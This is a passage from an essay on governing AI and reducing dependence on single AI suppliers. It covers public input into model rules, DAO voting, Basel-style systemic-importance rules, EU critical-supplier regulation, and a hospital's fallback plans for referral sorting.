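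Public ownership also differs from a commons in Ostrom's sense. Garrido-Merchán defines a commons by whether its community makes the decisions together. Governments and the European Commission run EuroHPC, and researchers apply to it for computing time, so it is closer to a public service. If a hospital relied on a model that its government owned, one minister might be able to withdraw the model. Giving users seats on the governing board and a guaranteed period of access would reduce that risk.

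Data may be easier to hold in common than computing power. In a data trust, trustees have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose data they hold. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation, as in a credit union. Patients at fifty hospitals could use either arrangement to decide which companies may train on their records and on what terms. Their bargaining power would depend on how many joined, and a company that could get similar records elsewhere might ignore them.

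### Public input into a model's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write the rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained Claude on a "constitution", a list of principles its staff had chosen. During training, an AI grader compares two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The model learns to give answers like the one it picked.

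For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 were left after the organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or impractical.

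The software sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group likely to agree with it, which protects minorities from being outvoted. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. This is well below the effective cut-off of about 0.72, even if the first group is so large that 90% of all participants agree.

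It also removes the questions on which people disagree most. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A model still has to answer questions that involve this choice, so its answers depend on the rest of its training.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half of the ideas in the public's rules matched those in Anthropic's. The public's rules put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They also described what a model should do, rather than what it should avoid, more often than Anthropic's did.

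Researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability, though Anthropic called the difference small. Both models' answers were closer to those of American liberals than to those of conservatives. The tests did not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution, so they can't show how much influence the public's rules had.

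The organisers also shaped the result by deciding who counted as the public, which statements to remove and how to turn the rest into training principles. Anthropic doubted that the team could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. A town council or hospital that wanted to repeat the exercise would probably need a developer's cooperation at every stage.

The experiment has had a modest influence. By the time it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic had added one principle from the experiment, about respecting the rights of people with disabilities. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries about its own rules and changed some of those rules. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons for its rules. In each case the company decided which suggestions to accept.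 Public input gives developers better information about what people want, but it gives the public no power unless developers must act on it or publicly explain why they won't.

### When anyone can buy a vote

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) give their members binding votes. A DAO keeps its rules and often its money in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Members usually get one vote for each digital token they own, and anyone can buy tokens. Some networks that train AI models use similar systems.

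In practice, a few large owners usually decide votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how DAOs vote. In a study of 342 DAOs, voters who each held more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. Participation averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70 to 80% in ordinary companies. Another study, of 872 DAOs, found that founders, developers and other insiders typically had enough votes to decide by themselves in about 7.5% of them.

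When small owners rarely vote, large owners have a much bigger share of the votes than of the tokens. Suppose ten people own 30% of a DAO's tokens and always vote, while thousands of others own the remaining 70% but vote with only 6% of their tokens. The small owners' votes then amount to 4.2% of all tokens, so the ten large owners cast 30 of every 34.2 votes, or about 88%. Not voting may be sensible for a small owner, since reading a technical proposal takes an evening and one small vote almost never changes the result.

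Tradable votes can also be abused. In 2024, someone known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to win a vote to move part of its reserves into a vault they controlled. If tradable votes governed a widely used AI model, a rich company could buy enough of them to change the model's rules.

DAOs do have strengths. Anyone can inspect their votes and spending, and one raised over $40 million within days to bid for a copy of the US Constitution, then refunded its contributors when the bid failed. Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could vote on behalf of members who don't have time. This would raise turnout, but if most members used the same model, its developer could influence more votes than any token owner.

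Giving each person one vote would prevent anyone from buying control, but it is hard to stop people from voting under several identities in an anonymous network. Choosing a representative sample, as the 2023 experiment did, avoids both problems. It also lets participants spend a day on a question that most voters would give five minutes. Someone still has to pick the question and run the selection, and this should be a body that doesn't benefit from the answer.

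### Which decisions need a centre?

Ostrom supported local action without opposing central authority. Her 2010 article on climate change argued that countries still needed an enforceable treaty but should not wait for one before acting. When choosing which body should make a decision about AI, it helps to ask how far a mistake would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how much time there is, and who has the necessary knowledge.

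| Decision | Who should make it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone may publish a model that could help make a biological weapon | One authority, ideally international | One lenient country is enough to expose everyone, and nobody can recall the model |
| Whether to stop a model for a few days | Any of several regulators | Delay may be dangerous, and the stop soon ends |
| Whether to extend the stop | A majority of regulators, subject to a court | There is time to check the evidence |
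| How to report faults | One body that sets a common format | Separate records hide faults that appear in many places |
| Whether a model is safe enough | Several evaluators with different methods | They are less likely to share a blind spot |
| How cautious a referral model should be | Each hospital, within a safe range | Staff know their patients and equipment |
| Whether a public service should use AI at all | The community it serves | Most of the effects are local |

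The first row is the hardest to put into practice, because no international authority has the power to make that decision. Until one does, national governments can make it only for developers they have power over. Some decisions also fall into more than one row. For example, if each hospital sets its own level of caution, a patient might get an urgent appointment in one town but not in the next, which a national health service may reasonably consider unfair.

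Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would let governments temporarily centralise more decisions if AI became more dangerous very quickly. Governments would agree in advance on what should trigger this, and the extra powers would expire unless renewed. An AI emergency might have no obvious end, though, since each new model could be more dangerous than the last, and officials could always find a reason to renew the powers. One safeguard is to make later renewals harder, as South Africa's constitution does for states of emergency. Its parliament can approve the first extension by a simple majority, but every later one needs the support of 60% of its members.

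## What reduces dependence on a single supplier?

Dividing authority over AI does little to help a customer who can't do without one company's model. Financial regulators have worked on this kind of dependence since 2008, when governments rescued several banks because letting them collapse would have done more damage. The rules that followed try to make the most important banks less likely to fail and discourage them from becoming more important.

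### How the Basel rules treat the largest banks

The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree on common banking standards, gives each large bank a score for systemic importance. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) says the score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail. The score gives equal weight to size, activity abroad, connections to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. A bank with 3% of the total for a large sample of banks gets 300 points.

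The score determines how much extra capital the bank needs. Capital is money from shareholders, which the bank can lose and still repay its depositors and lenders. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans and investments count for more. The table combines the thresholds in the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019) with the November 2026 list, as reported in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

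| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The Committee deliberately set the top bucket above every existing bank. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that grew from bucket 4 into bucket 5 would need another €10 billion in capital from its shareholders. The Committee would then add a sixth bucket at 4.5%, so the largest bank would still face a higher requirement if it kept growing. A bank that falls short of its requirement must limit its dividends until it rebuilds its capital. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) adds that these banks also need further funding that can absorb losses, plans for winding them up safely, and closer supervision.

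No bank is in the top bucket, but it is hard to know whether any would have grown that large without the threat of a higher surcharge. The rules haven't made the group smaller, since the 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the previous two. Governments can also change how strict the rules are. American surcharges exceed the Basel ones by the widest margin on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*), but planned Federal Reserve reforms could narrow the gap.

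The Committee caps the points a bank can get for being hard to replace, because this category had a greater effect than the Committee intended on banks that dominate payments and custody. In its worked example, an imaginary bank that holds a fifth of all assets in custody scores 283 overall, which puts it in bucket 2. Without the cap, it would score 350 and be in bucket 3. A regulator that copied the formula for AI companies would also limit the category that matters most to the hospital.

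### What would play the part of capital?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites these buckets and suggests that society might impose heavier obligations on AI companies with greater systemic importance. It does not specify the obligations or the thresholds.

Basel's thresholds would not work for AI, which is already far more concentrated than banking. In late 2025, the three leading sellers of model access to businesses each held about 29% of that market on average. Scored on market share alone, that is more than 2,900 points, over five times the score at which Basel's top bucket begins. Regulators could set the empty top bucket above today's leaders, which would accept the present concentration. They could also set it below them, a choice banks never faced, which would press the leaders to shrink.

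A provider's capital also does little to protect users from many AI failures. It can absorb financial losses, but if the model a hospital uses to sort referrals fails, the hospital still needs another way to sort them.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes "safety buffers" instead: more testing, more independent audits, tighter limits on what a model may do and slower deployment. How much of this a company owes would depend partly on a model's "effective compute-at-risk",

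*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act, and *R* is how widely people use it. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the highest level in the industry. Two other measures would adjust the requirement. One counts hours of expert testing and gives more weight to testers who are independent and have full access, so an hour with only public access might count for a fifth of an hour with the model's internals. The other records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

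Suppose a new frontier model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and has an *A* of 0.8, but few people use it yet, so *R* is 0.1. Its ECAR is 4 × 10²⁵. An older model that took a tenth as much training, with an *A* of 0.2, is used everywhere, so *R* is 1. Its ECAR is 10²⁵, a quarter as high. Ranking the new model higher makes sense if the worry is a model that acts against its users, but much less sense if the worry is an outage, because the formula ignores whether users could replace the model. Mehta also designs the system first for models that companies use internally, so it would not initially cover the model the hospital uses.

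Testing and audits make a failure less likely but don't give customers a backup when one happens. A provider could keep spare computers in another region in case of a data-centre fault, old versions of the model ready to run in case of a bad update, and a copy of the model with a trustee who could operate it if the company went bankrupt. However, thieves could also target the trustee's copy, and a government order could cover the trustee as well as the provider. Requirements to keep these backups are closer to capital requirements than anything in the formula, and a regulator could raise them as a provider's customers became harder to move to another supplier.

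Mehta's comparison with banking also includes a "living will", a company's plan for shutting down or retiring a model safely. Writing one can reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta would apply the strictest rules to "systemically important AI institutions". Mehta accepts that the comparison fails in places. Nobody can check a model's abilities the way an accountant checks a balance sheet, and a central bank can't fix an AI failure by lending money.

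Companies would also try to game the measures. Banks did this by choosing convenient assumptions about their own risks, and the Basel rules now require a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets to count as at least 72.5% of the standard calculation. An AI company could understate how independently its model acts, so Mehta wants standard tables for assigning the scores.

### What advisers to European regulators recommend

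In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) look at the problem from the perspective of banks that use AI. They wrote the report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, and summarised it in a VoxEU column, *AI and Systemic Risk*.

Five familiar sources of financial crises are too little ready cash, exposure to the same risks, close connections between firms, services nobody else can provide, and heavy borrowing. One ranking of eleven features of AI that could make these worse puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first, followed by concentration among a few providers and then the use of similar models, which could lead many firms to buy or sell at the same moment. The ranking is a judgement, since no AI failure has yet caused a financial crisis.

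Two features lower on the list suggest how a supplier could be lost without a technical fault or a government order. A provider could lose a court case over its training data or its liability for bad advice. If users discovered a flaw in a model they did not understand, they might all abandon it at once, as depositors do in a bank run.

Most of the proposed remedies apply to the financial sector. Cecchetti and colleagues propose adjusting banks' capital and cash requirements, strengthening the circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast, labelling financial products that use AI, and giving supervisors more staff and expertise. This emphasis is understandable because financial supervisors have no authority over the main AI developers. However, while more capital might help a bank survive a week of bad decisions by its AI model, it wouldn't provide an alternative to that model.

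The proposal that AI providers should have "skin in the game" could do more to reduce dependence. If a provider owed each of 1,000 hospitals $1,000 for every hour its model was down, 88 hours of downtime a year would cost it $88 million, giving it a strong reason to spend money on preventing outages. But a small provider might be unable to take on that liability, so the rule could drive customers towards the largest companies unless the payments were capped or insured.

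### Rules for critical suppliers

The EU already supervises some technology companies because banks depend on them. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave the important ones. The three European financial supervisors used these registers to look for critical providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On November 18, 2025, they named 19. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) adds that the rest include data-centre, network and specialist financial technology companies.

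DORA sets out four criteria for designation:

- how much a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that use it are
- how far those firms rely on it for critical functions
- how hard it would be to replace

The AI Act lacks the last of these. A provider has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, and purely domestic suppliers are exempt.

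Supervisors can question and inspect designated companies, and fine them if they refuse to cooperate. But supervisors can only recommend changes to a company's systems. If the company ignores a recommendation, national regulators may, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. This threat is weakest against the suppliers banks depend on most, because carrying it out would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

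In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators then set rules for the supplier's most important services, covering how it tests its systems, manages changes, reports incidents and helps customers when a service ends.

As of October 2026, no regime had designated a company as a critical supplier because it develops a general-purpose model, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). DORA's criteria do not appear to prevent this, and the cloud companies already designated under DORA sell access to models. But a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may record Amazon as its main supplier, which could understate Anthropic's importance.

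The same paper notes that both regimes require firms or supervisors to assess concentration but do not limit it. It argues for caps and for a charge that rises as more firms share the same underlying technology. A charge seems safer for now because there are so few capable providers. A cap could force a bank to move critical work to a weaker model, while a charge would let it keep the better model if that was worth the money.

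Neither regime was written for hospitals. The register would be the cheapest part for a health ministry to copy. It could show that the hospital, the ambulance service and the pharmacy supplier all use the same model and have chosen the same backup.

### What the hospital can do

Suppose the hospital receives 200 referrals a day, and a nurse takes three minutes to sort each one by hand. The costs below are rough illustrations based on those figures and the chip prices given earlier for a large open-weight model.

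| Measure | Main cost | What it covers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider in a different cloud | About 170 hours of nurses' time to prepare tests, plus engineering | One provider's outage, bankruptcy or retired model | Shared suppliers, shared errors, an order covering both |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | About $1,700 a year if used only for monthly tests, $153,000 if always on | Withdrawal of every closed model | A shortage of chips, flaws in the model itself |
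| Sorting by hand | About 120 hours of practice a year | Any failure of the AI, once staff notice it | Anything longer than two days |
| Contract terms on notice and portability | Lawyers, and perhaps a higher price | Planned retirements, price rises | Sudden failures |
| Rehearsal | One slow day at a time | Weaknesses in all the other measures | Failures nobody thought to rehearse |

The second provider can charge by the request, so its usage fees are small and most of the expense is testing. Two nurses could each judge 1,000 past referrals at five minutes apiece, which would take about 170 hours in total, and the hospital could then test any new model on those cases automatically. If it also sends a few live referrals to the second provider every day, it will find out quickly when the connection breaks.

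Renting chips for the open-weight model costs $17.50 an hour. If the hospital rents them only for an eight-hour test each month, it pays $140 a month, but every other hospital may want the same chips on the day an order cuts off access to the closed models. The hospital could reserve chips permanently for about $153,000 a year, or share that cost with other hospitals. Sharing works for tests and for outages that affect only one hospital, but less well when all of them need the model at once.

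Sorting by hand is the only fallback in the table that needs no AI, but staff get worse at it without practice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites research in which regular use of AI contributed to doctors finding growths less often during bowel examinations. It also describes how Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, cut back on hiring. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company had to start recruiting again. A hospital can't rehire and train nurses in the two days before patients come to harm. The paper recommends giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a plan for returning the work to people.

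Portability means being able to move work to another supplier without starting again. The hospital should own its instructions to the model, its test cases and the record of past decisions. If it paid to train a closed model further on its own records, it can usually take the records elsewhere but not the trained model. The notice period in the contract should be longer than the time it takes to check a replacement. If checking takes three months and the provider gives 30 days' notice, the hospital has no checked model for about two months. With test cases ready, the check might take two weeks, which fits within the notice period. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to let customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027.

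These measures can look adequate on paper and still fail in a real outage. The hospital should therefore test them by switching off its main model at a planned time, with extra staff on duty. It may learn that the backup uses the same login service or that nobody on the night shift knows how to start it. One rehearsal should assume that every American model is unavailable. I expect most hospitals would gain more from these rehearsals than from signing a third contract.

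### Can competition policy help?

Customers can spread their work across suppliers only if several suppliers exist and remain separate. If four companies offer a suitable model, a hospital can choose from six pairs of providers. If two of the four merge, only three pairs are left, and a hospital that used both merging companies loses its backup even though its contracts haven't changed. Blocking such a merger protects customers from this loss, even if it does not lower prices.

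Exclusive deals can tie a developer to one cloud. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that some partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers required the developer to spend much of the cloud company's investment on that company's own services. If regulators limited such terms and more models were available through several clouds, a hospital whose cloud failed could switch to another and keep using the model it had already tested. However, cloud companies may invest less in developers if they can't count on their business.

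Governments could also help new companies enter the market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests infrastructure, money and data trusts for newcomers, and Cecchetti and colleagues want a review of competition policy. Access to computing power would probably matter most, because training is expensive.

The main objection is that economies of scale will concentrate the market again. In a standard economic model, *n* similar companies share a market where customers spend *S* in total, and each earns *S*/*n*² before paying its fixed costs, *F*. Companies keep entering until those earnings no longer cover *F*, so the market supports about √(*S*/*F*) companies. If customers spend $100 billion and a competitive AI model costs $4 billion, there is room for five companies. If public computing power halved that cost, there would be room for seven rather than ten, because each new rival also pushes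 prices down.

The leading companies can respond to a subsidy for newcomers by spending more. If they quadruple the cost of a competitive model to $16 billion, the same market supports only two companies. The economist John Sutton argued that this tends to happen in industries where spending more makes a product better, which fairly describes frontier AI. The subsidy would then have to grow every year to keep the newcomers competitive.

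Rules can increase dependence on large suppliers. Mehta warns that only large companies may be able to comply with expensive safety requirements, and proposes scaling the requirements to each company's abilities and reach. Designating a supplier can also backfire if customers take this as a sign that the government will never let the supplier fail. The Basel Committee cites the expectation of a rescue as a reason for regulating large banks, because it encourages risk-taking and distorts competition.

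The objection is much stronger for training frontier models than for running ordinary ones. A hospital that sorts referrals may not need the newest model, and a company that hosts an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for training it. Many hosts could therefore compete to run the same model even if only three companies could afford to build its successor. Competition policy can protect that market fairly cheaply by keeping chips available to independent hosts and preventing cloud companies from making it costly to leave. But it can't make developers keep publishing their models, and a flaw in a popular model would still reach every host that offered it.
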